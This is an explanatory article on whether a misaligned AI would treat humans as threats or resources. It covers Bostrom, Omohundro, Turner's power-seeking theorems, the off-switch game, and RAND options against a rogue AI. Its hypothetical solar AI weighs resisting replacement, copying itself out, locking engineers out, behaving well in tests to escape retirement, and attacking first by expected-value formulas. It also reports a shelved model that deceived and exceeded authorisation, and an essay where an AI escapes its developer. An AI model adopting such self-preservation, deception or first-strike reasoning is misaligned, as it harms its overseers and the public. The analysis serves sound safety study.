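# Would humans be a threat to an AI, and would that give it reason to harm them?

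## What is the argument that an AI would have reason to harm humans?

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could have reason to harm humans, even without ill will, if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers and users did not want. According to the threat argument, such an AI would have reason to harm people because they could switch it off, retrain it or build a competitor to it. According to the resource argument, it would have reason to harm them because they occupy land, burn fuel and run computers that it could put to its own use. Writers often treat the two as a single argument, but they rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the other is right.

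Suppose a power company trains an AI to run its solar farms. The company wants cheap and reliable electricity, but training leaves the AI with a slightly different goal, to produce as much electricity as possible over the next fifty years. Nobody notices, because for a long time both goals call for the same actions. Then the AI reads in the engineers' messages that the company may replace it with a newer model that will idle the panels when demand is low. The new model would produce less electricity over the fifty years, so the AI's goal gives it a reason to avoid being replaced. The AI could do nothing or argue against the replacement, but it could also copy itself to another company's servers, lock the engineers out, or do something worse. It could also produce more electricity by putting panels on land now occupied by farms and towns.

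### Goals and instrumental goals

An AI has a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it picks its actions by how well they bring about some outcome. High intelligence does not guarantee a goal that people would like. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. His example was a superhumanly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. The thesis is about what is possible and does not address how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

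An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. Bostrom gave the example of filing a tax return, which few people do for its own sake but most do because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want. He argued that some instrumental goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals, he said, include staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unaltered and acquiring resources.

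He attached two conditions to the first of them. The final goal has to extend some way into the future, and the agent's continued presence has to help achieve it. For software that can copy itself, the survival of any one copy may matter little if something else keeps pursuing the goal. The solar AI stands to lose from being replaced only because the new model has a different goal. It would have no reason to object to a successor that also maximised output.

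### The premises

The threat argument runs as follows.

1. The AI pursues a goal that its makers do not share, and success depends on what happens well into the future.
2. The AI would achieve less of that goal if humans shut it down, retrained it or built a rival with a different goal.
3. Humans are able to do these things, and the AI cannot rule out that they will.
4. The AI has some means of taking that ability away from them.
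5. Using those means promises more, by the measure of the goal, than leaving humans alone, even after the AI has allowed for the chance of failure, the loss of human help and any peaceful way of staying safe.
6. Nothing else in the AI's goals or training weighs heavily enough against the harm.

It follows that the AI has reason to harm humans. The resource argument keeps premise 1, that the AI has a goal humans don't share, and premise 6, that nothing outweighs its reason to harm them, but replaces the premises between them with three others.

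7. More energy, matter or computing power would always let the AI achieve more of its goal.
8. Humans use, occupy or consist of some of what it could use.
9. The AI can take these things from humans at a cost below what it gains, and more cheaply than it could trade for them or find them elsewhere.

Premise 3 involves uncertainty about human intentions. The solar AI has read that the company may replace it, but does not know whether this will happen. More information would reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it, because the engineers could change their minds, the company could be sold, or a firm the AI has never heard of could build the rival.

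But doubt alone does not establish the conclusion. Suppose that the AI achieves nothing if humans stop it or if it attacks them and fails, and that it loses nothing in a successful attack. Let *p* be the chance that humans stop it if it leaves them alone, and *q* the chance that an attack succeeds. Attacking then beats waiting only if *q* is greater than 1 − *p*. An AI that puts the risk of being stopped at 5% needs more than a 95% chance of winning before an attack makes sense. If it puts the risk at 60%, it needs more than a 40% chance. Any losses from fighting raise the chance of winning it needs, and so does any peaceful way of lowering the risk, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5.

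The argument also leaves open whether an AI would actually harm humans, since other reasons could outweigh its reason to do so. Bostrom cautioned that his thesis lets us predict which instrumental goals an agent will pursue, but not the particular steps it will take.

### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper in 2008, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could not play chess without power. It would also seek space, time, energy and matter,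 with no built-in concern for whom it hurt in the process.

Five years later, Omohundro (2013) extended the chess robot example to killing in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping him permanently, and the score it maximises includes no penalty for murder. The roboticist's persistence is a stronger assumption than premise 3, which requires only that humans might act. The lack of a penalty for murder is premise 6. Omohundro also wrote that AI systems would have a motive to take resources held by others by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He listed trade first but did not say when an AI would move on to the other methods.

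The most quoted line on the subject supports only the resource argument. Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist writing for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, said that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The line comes at the end of a scenario in which the AI already has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange the solar system without anyone being able to stop it. Humans pose no significant threat to an AI in that position. Yudkowsky later made the point in economic terms, in a list of premises that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one. As Caplan (2016) reproduces it, leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, because the AI gives up whatever else it could have made from them.

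Bostrom argued in a footnote to his 2012 paper that an AI could have reason to harm humans both as threats and as resources: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He was certain only about the resources. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), quotes the same words from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide public. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate humans to keep them from switching it off, and it might also want their atoms. Bostrom limited the claim to an agent powerful enough to get its way.

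### Neither hatred nor consciousness

None of the nine premises involves anger, resentment or a wish to dominate. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues described a danger that comes from indifference, and dismissed as science fiction the idea that robots would rebel because they came to resent their low status.

The AI doesn't need a survival instinct either. An essay in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because it can't finish the errand if it is switched off. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a milder example in which an AI steers its coffee robot clear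 of a truck. A human would dodge the truck out of fear, while the AI avoids it because its plan would otherwise fail.

The argument doesn't require consciousness either, so someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can accept every premise above. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allowed that some systems might be so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and he still expected them to reason instrumentally. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist.

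### What kind of harm, and from how strong an AI

Harming humans could mean hindering, disempowering, or killing them. An AI hinders people when it frustrates a particular attempt to stop it, for example by lying about its plans or disabling an off switch. It disempowers them when it removes their ability to stop or hinder it at all, whether or not anyone dies. The threat argument alone supports killing people only where that is the easiest or surest way to disempower them, because people who can no longer interfere are no longer a threat.

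The resource argument applies even to disarmed people, because they still eat, heat their homes and take up land. The AI need not aim to kill them; they could die because it had taken the resources they need to live. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own projects, and noted that human survival would then become unlikely.

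The argument also depends on how strong the AI is. An AI too weak to resist humans is in the most danger from them but can do the least about it, so premise 4, on the means, fails. It may still hinder its owners in small ways or wait until it is stronger. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, because being destroyed would end its work.

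A moderately powerful AI might win a conflict with humanity but could also lose it, a situation Carl Shulman examined in 2010. The threat argument is strongest for such an AI because humans are still dangerous to it and it has some means of acting against them, but the risk of defeat also matters most here. If Anyone Builds It, in *Instrumental Convergence*, also points out that an AI would not want humans to create another superhuman AI that might compete with it. Because it can't control when they will do so, a young AI might act before it is ready.

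An overwhelmingly powerful AI would almost certainly win a conflict with humans. It would have little to fear from people but would also lose little by removing them, so the argument that it would harm them rests mainly on the resources it could gain. The best-known versions of the argument assume an AI this powerful. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, restated the argument of Bostrom's book as explicit premises, one of which is that the AI could bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Bostrom's account of unlimited expansion applies to an agent without serious rivals. Where other powerful agents may exist, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the matter "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that different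 kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power, so an argument that holds at one level need not hold at the next.

### The disputed premises

Critics have disputed premise 1 more than any other. The goal of Omohundro's chess robot covers the whole world, including the roboticist and the plug, whereas an ordinary chess program searches through chess moves. A blog post from Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), disputes that a program's goal extends beyond the search space its programmers gave it. Agar made a related objection. He separated the claim that AI progress is likely to produce a machine with the goal of human extinction from the claim that people could do little to stop such a machine if it existed. He argued that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the second claim. His example of a machine that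 knows a great deal but can do very little was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer of 2011. The distinction it illustrates still holds, though the example is dated now that companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

Premise 2 assumes that shutdown would be a loss to the AI, which depends on exactly what its goal is. Premise 5 is open to question because an AI may gain more from cooperating with people than from harming them. Bostrom granted that an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with humans as long as that promised more digits. This did not reassure him, because the same AI would turn on them once doing so promised more.

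The disagreement over premise 6 is about engineering. Caplan, a sceptic, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice", and Omohundro never thought the drives he described were inevitable. He proposed building AI systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement. Agar expects researchers to learn how to make AIs friendly through ordinary progress in the field. Bostrom replied to such hopes in 2014 that nobody yet knew how to do this, and that several plausible approaches would fail.

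Premise 7 looks false for any AI with a modest goal. Bostrom challenged this with the example of an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. But he added that the extra checks must require no sacrifice that matters to the AI, and a conflict with humanity might well be such a sacrifice. Premise 9 is uncertain for a different reason. As Omohundro noted, most resources are in space, so everything people hold is a tiny part of what a capable AI could eventually reach. It would therefore gain little by robbing them, and perhaps just as little by going around them.

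## Would humans be a threat to an AI's goals?

Humans threaten an AI's goal only if stopping the AI would set that goal back (premise 2 of the threat argument) and humans are able to stop it (premise 3). Philosophers and computer scientists have debated premise 2 using theorems and thought experiments. Premise 3 looks less obvious than it once did, because large models now run in several data centres at once and can't be shut down by unplugging one computer.

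### Does an AI lose anything when humans stop it?

A switched-off AI can do nothing more for its goal, but how much less of the goal is achieved depends on what happens afterwards. If its likely successor has nearly the same goal, the AI has little to gain from fighting. Suppose the replacement model would produce 90% of what the solar AI would have produced over the fifty years. Suppose also that the AI puts the risk of replacement at 60%, that a failed attack ends in the same replacement, and that any fight destroys panels that account for 3% of the fifty years' output. Attacking then gives a higher expected output than waiting only if the chance of winning is above 70%. If the company were going to scrap the solar farms instead, so that stopping the AI meant no electricity at all, the threshold would fall to 43%.

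Retraining can be worse for the AI's original goal than shutdown. An AI that is shut down does nothing more for that goal, but a retrained AI may use all its skill to pursue a different one, such as keeping the panels idle when demand is low.

### Counting goals

The argument so far concerns one AI with one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove more generally that shutdown is a loss for most of the goals an agent could have. A decision tree simpler than theirs shows the idea.

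```
start ─┬─ shut down ──> Off
       │
       └─ stay on ──┬──> A
                    ├──> B
                    └──> C
```

In a simple example, an AI chooses once between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it can choose outcome A, B or C, which is then permanent. If it values all four outcomes differently, it can rank them in 24 possible orders. Shutting down comes first in six of these. In the other 18, the AI does best by staying on, because the outcome it values most is A, B or C. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99% of the orders. Staying on is usually best because it gives the AI more outcomes to choose from, even though none of these rankings includes a wish to survive.

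Turner and colleagues used the framework of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. A reward function gives every state of the world a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. To define "most", they took a reward function, shuffled its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counted how many of the shuffled versions favoured each action. Suppose two actions lead to different regions of states, the larger region contains a copy of everything the smaller one offers, and neither can be reached in any other way. They proved that at least as many shuffled versions then favour the action leading to the larger region as favour the other action.

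They also gave power a definition. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there on average, over the range of goals it might have:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that a perfect player could collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent couldn't affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the value of each outcome in the tree is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the state reached by staying on is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

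The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it cannot leave, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. So for most possible reward functions, including many unlike the game's real score, a player maximizing long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

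They only conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems cover optimal behavior in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and no trained system behaves optimally in the real world. They wrote that nobody yet understood formally "if, when, or why" policies that seek power tend to disempower others.

### Gallow's random desires

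In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to examine a similar question and reached a more mixed conclusion. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the options are, so rationality alone doesn't bias her towards staying alive.

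A bias does appear when one choice leads to further choices. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. Waiting is much more likely to be the better choice, because today's prize is worth taking only if it beats every later one. The tree above works the same way, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that a bias towards options that leave more choices open would lead an AI to attack humans, or even to preserve itself. Suppose Sia, an AI with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so random desires heavily favour it in the first round, though it may kill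 her. A world without people might also contain fewer choices for Sia, because other agents tend to force decisions on one another.

Gallow found a second bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. Trying to remove humans could be less predictable than leaving them alone, because the result depends on how they respond, even if a future without them would be more predictable. He also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to choose 500,000,000.

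His third finding does bear on premise 2. In many simple decisions, an agent with random desires will more often than not prefer to keep them. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will lead her to choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two outcomes she likes better, and if she changes them, she gets a third outcome, *a* with altered desires. When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she does better by keeping her desires two times in three. Gallow calls preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and it would give an AI a reason to resist retraining. He grants that humans might be a lasting threat to Sia's desires, but says they might also help her satisfy them, and that which matters more depends on what the desires are.

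*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by the journal Philosophical Studies, rejects even this, because it holds that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at. This seems right about the agent after the change, but it is less convincing about the agent beforehand, which still has the goal and can foresee that it won't be pursued after retraining. Whether or not giving in is irrational, the solar AI can work out in advance that its retrained self will produce less electricity.

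### From wanting power to taking it from people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may stop well short of catastrophe. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is needed to get from the theorems to the end of human control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

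Thorstad says that the theorems mostly help explain why an AI would resist shutdown if it were already pursuing a goal whose success would disempower humanity. They do not explain why it would have such a goal. An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense is only putting itself in a good position to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or to drink green tea.

Thorstad then applies the counting argument to a case where it favours a harmless outcome. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. One reply is to accept this result, but then developers have an easy cure for dangerous AI. The other reply, with which Thorstad has some sympathy, is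 that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. But that reply abandons the counting method, because the number of outcomes on a branch is then a poor guide to what the agent will choose.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and with more crimes on the list, most of the shuffled versions would favour crime. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did, because his upbringing made some values far more likely than others. He expects training to do the same for an AI.

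Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that the shuffled versions are not all equally likely, because designers try to specify good reward functions, but added that it may be hard to find functions that do not reward dangerous power-seeking. Later theorists have tried to include training in the mathematics. Thorstad cites a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents". A defender of the argument can also say that training narrows an AI's goals only in the kinds of situation it covers. An AI with a real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown may be in a situation it has never met, where several goals that all fitted its training call for different actions.

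Thorstad thinks that broad training makes such surprises rarer. As an example, he asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do given a real opportunity. Experiments in which models face a simulated shutdown, discussed in a later section, provide more direct evidence.

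The critics seem right that a count of possible goals is little evidence of which goals AI systems will have. But the threat argument doesn't need the count, because under premise 1 the AI already has a long-term goal that its makers do not share. If the AI's own work would help achieve that goal, stopping the AI would make the goal harder to achieve. The theorems could have strengthened the argument by giving a reason to expect such goals even when nobody intends them, but they do not yet do so.

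### When an AI should leave the switch alone

So far, the human who can switch the AI off has been an obstacle. But if the AI's goal is to do what the human wants, the human's decision to switch it off is also useful information about what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model based on this idea.

A robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether the action it is considering is best. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce what it would like to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

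Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Leaving the switch working is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, even though the robot thinks the action is probably good.

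If the human makes a mistake with probability *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. That is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot expects the human to be wrong more often than that, acting without asking is better by the human's own standards.

As the robot becomes surer of itself, it has to trust the human's judgement more for deferring to be worthwhile. The figures below use the same stakes of plus or minus 10.

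| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring is better if the human's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | below 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | below 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | below 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

In each row, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is certain, deferring to a human who never errs is only as good as acting, and deferring to one who might err is worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this as a general result. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. An AI far more capable than people might similarly conclude that it should not let adults switch it off.

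Later papers have relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied several kinds of imperfect human reasoning. They again found that an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

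None of this protects anyone from a misaligned AI, because the game assumes that the robot wants what is good for the human. Suppose the solar AI plans to cover a town's farmland with panels, and the plan is worth +10 by its own goal. It knows that the engineers would hate the idea and puts the chance that they would stop it at 95%. Asking first is then worth 0.5 (5% of 10), and going ahead without asking is worth 10. The engineers are not mistaken about what they want, and the better they judge it, the less the AI gains by asking. When they press the switch, the AI learns nothing about how to produce more electricity, so for its purposes the shutdown might as well have been caused by lightning, which is the comparison Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for a shutdown that carries no information.

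So the game describes a way to build AI systems that would not treat their overseers as a threat, provided that developers can make an AI uncertain about what humans want and keep it uncertain. Keeping it uncertain may be the harder part. In the model, the AI can learn what the human wants only from the human's use of the switch. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act. Designers can't solve this problem by making the AI as unsure as possible, because an AI with no idea what people want is useless.

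### What humans can do to an AI

As long as a model runs only on its developer's machines, people can do almost anything to it. They can take it out of service, delete the numbers that store what it has learned, retrain it, or limit the tools and accounts it may use. They might do so without knowing its goals have gone wrong, since companies also replace models for ordinary commercial reasons.

Developers also hold models back over safety. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,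 said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

The model OpenAI decided not to release was better than earlier models at finishing demanding work without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI gave up that improvement, at least for the time being, and said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Reporter.gr calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It adds that in the preceding weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both urged the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models and had said they would limit their own pace.

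Shelving a model does not necessarily mean deleting it, and neither account says that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to prevent the decision. Still, the case supports premise 3 for models that a developer controls, because people stopped a valuable product over how it behaved in tests. An AI with a long-term goal of its own could conclude that it should behave well in tests, which would let it escape the threat without harming anybody.

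### Stopping an AI that has spread

If an AI has copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, retraining is no longer possible, because nobody can be sure of reaching every copy. Police could enter a data centre and switch it off, and an army could bomb it, but they would have to know where the copies were, and some might be in countries that refused to help. Governments could make the search easier in advance by tracking who owns high-end chips and by requiring chips that can report their location.

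Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what options would be left if these measures failed. He imagined an AI spread across the world's computers that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and chose three responses that a government could in principle carry out quickly and alone. The government could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics and power grids over a wide area. It could try to shut down the global internet. Or it could release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

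*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) summarises a study that found no dependable weapon against an AI. It describes each option as highly uncertain, extremely hard to carry out, and catastrophic for people who had nothing to do with the AI. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers would also disable those that hospitals and water companies need.

Shutting down the internet may be practically impossible because it has so many cables and spare routes. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes one way to attempt it, which is to interfere with the protocols that the internet's separate networks use to exchange data. The specialised AI has a different weakness, since the rogue AI might turn it to its own use.

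Deciding how to respond could also take time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss options and recommend a response to the president. An AI that acts within minutes would start before any such committee had settled on a recommendation.

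These findings weaken premise 3, because humans are less able to stop an AI once it has spread. But if the AI relies on the same power stations and data centres as everybody else, the pulse would badly hurt both it and its goal, even if some copies survived. Humans would also accept that much damage only if they expected something worse from the AI, and they would hardly consider their most destructive options unless it had already attacked them or seemed about to. So an AI deciding whether to harm humans has to consider how dangerous they would be if it left them in peace, and that danger consists mostly of ordinary shutdown, retraining and replacement.

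### The threat of a rival

These measures all matter less as an AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main threat people would pose to a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, is that they might build another one. Guns and power switches would not be enough to stop it, but people with enough chips and the knowledge to train a second superintelligence could create an AI able to compete with it.

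Unlike the other threats, a rival AI can arise without anyone intending to threaten the first AI, even if everyone is well disposed towards it. In the solar example, the company wants a model that follows the grid's needs and doesn't know that the present one objects. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI kept working towards models that it expects to be even more capable. If an AI does nothing, its makers, another company or a government may therefore produce a stronger AI with a different goal.

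The AI could try to get ahead by building its own successor, but like its makers, it would have to find a way to give the new system the goals it wants. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, imagines a model called LLM-X that judges building a successor too risky. LLM-X would have to solve this problem in secret, and if the problem remains hard, the successor might turn on LLM-X just as LLM-X turned on its makers. LLM-X instead escapes from its developer and tries to secure its own existence.

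A rival AI may not always be so great a threat. Its goal might barely conflict with the first AI's, or it might prefer bargaining to fighting. The first AI would also have a head start, which could be a large advantage if capable systems can quickly make themselves more capable. And training a rival takes advanced chips, electricity and a large organisation, all of which a sufficiently powerful AI could monitor or control. The risk of a rival would therefore be a reason to take away people's means of building AI. A later section considers whether it would ever be a reason to kill them.

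### How the threat changes as the AI grows stronger

A few people can retire a current AI in an afternoon. If the AI has long-term goals, it should expect to be retired soon, because developers release newer models every few months. But as long as it runs only on its developer's computers, harming people would usually make its position worse.

A moderately powerful AI might have copies in several countries, and some humans might not know that it exists. Humans could no longer retire it with one decision, but they could still hunt down its copies, destroy the data centres it needed or build a rival designed to exploit its weaknesses. Human intentions matter most to an AI at this level, because it could lose everything by wrongly trusting humans or by wrongly treating them as hostile.

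Even an overwhelmingly powerful AI could still face a rival as long as people could train one without its noticing. If it could monitor every large data centre and stop any training run it considered dangerous, humans would no longer be much of a threat to its goals, even if they opposed it.

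## When does fear of attack make it rational to attack first?

In one version of the threat argument, an AI would strike first because it could never be sure what humans would do. Whether that makes sense depends on how likely humans are to attack, how likely the AI is to win, and how much it would lose by waiting. Fear here means the probability the AI assigns to a human attack, where "attack" includes shutdown and retraining as well as the use of force.

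### An expected-value test

Suppose the AI scores every outcome by how far it advances the AI's goal, with 1 for winning a conflict against humans and 0 for losing one. Four other numbers then decide the matter:

- *p* is the chance that the AI wins if it strikes first.
- *q* is the chance that humans attack if it does not.
- *C* is the value of peace to the AI.
- *a* is the value of what the AI has left if humans strike first.

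Striking first is worth *p*. Waiting is worth *C* if humans stay peaceful and *a* if they attack, which averages out at (1 − *q*)*C* + *qa*. So the AI does better by attacking when

*p* > (1 − *q*)*C* + *qa*

If peace is worth more to the AI than a human attack would leave it, this is the same as

*q* > (*C* − *p*)/(*C* − *a*)

Setting *C* to 1 and *a* to 0 gives the simpler test in the opening section, although that section used *p* for the risk from humans and *q* for the chance of victory.

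For the solar AI, peace might be worth 0.8, because people would keep some land for farms and towns. A human attack might leave it with 0.1, because a hidden copy could survive.

| AI's chance of winning if it strikes first | Attacking is better if the chance of a human attack is |
|---|---|
| 5% | never high enough |
| 30% | above 71% |
| 60% | above 29% |
| 90% | anything, even zero |

With these values, fear can change the AI's decision only if its chance of winning is between 10% and 80%. Above 80%, the AI gains more by attacking than it would from a guaranteed peace. Below 10%, it does better by letting humans strike first and keeping whatever survives.

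Even inside that range, a small doubt about human intentions rarely changes the AI's decision. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that humans will attack, the value of waiting falls from 0.8 to 0.793, which changes the decision only if its chance of winning is between 79.3% and 80%. A 30% chance of attack lowers the value of waiting to 0.59, which changes the decision if its chance of winning is between 59% and 80%.

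At the other extreme, if an AI is certain that humans will attack (*q* = 1), the value of peace drops out of the formula, and the AI should attack whenever its chance of winning, *p*, is above *a*, which is 10% here. This is worrying because an AI might well expect its developer to retire it, but the result depends on *a* being low. With a like-minded successor, *a* might be 0.7, and the AI would then need a better than 70% chance of winning.

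Peace can also be worth more than victory, for instance to an AI that needs people to run the power stations. Suppose *C* is 1.2, *a* is still 0.1, and the AI is sure to win. It would gain nothing by attacking peaceful humans, but it would do better to attack if it thought the chance of a human attack was above 18%. Fear could therefore lead even a very strong AI to attack if humans were both useful to it and able to hurt it.

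The philosopher and AI researcher Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on what the AI expects from cooperating, compared with what it expects from successful and from failed aggression. He concluded that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, because such an AI is less likely to win and therefore also has less motive to fight.

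The combined effect can be large. In the example above, if the chance of a human attack is 20%, waiting is worth 0.66 to the AI. It will then attack if its chance of winning is 90%, and humanity will probably lose. If its chance of winning is 60%, it won't attack, so cutting that chance by a third prevents the attack. But if the chance of a human attack rises to 30%, waiting is worth only 0.59, and the weaker AI attacks too. Shulman's point is therefore most reassuring when the AI has good reason to expect peace.

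For an overwhelmingly powerful AI, *a* is almost as high as *C*, so fear hardly matters. A comment on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point, that killing most humans to win a conflict is most plausible for a weak AI. By the comment's rough estimate, a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources on security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it.

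### Fear of the other side's fear

The test treats *q* as a fixed number, like the chance of rain. But people decide whether to attack an AI partly by guessing what it will do, and the AI's behaviour depends on its guess about them. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. Yet either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks he is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

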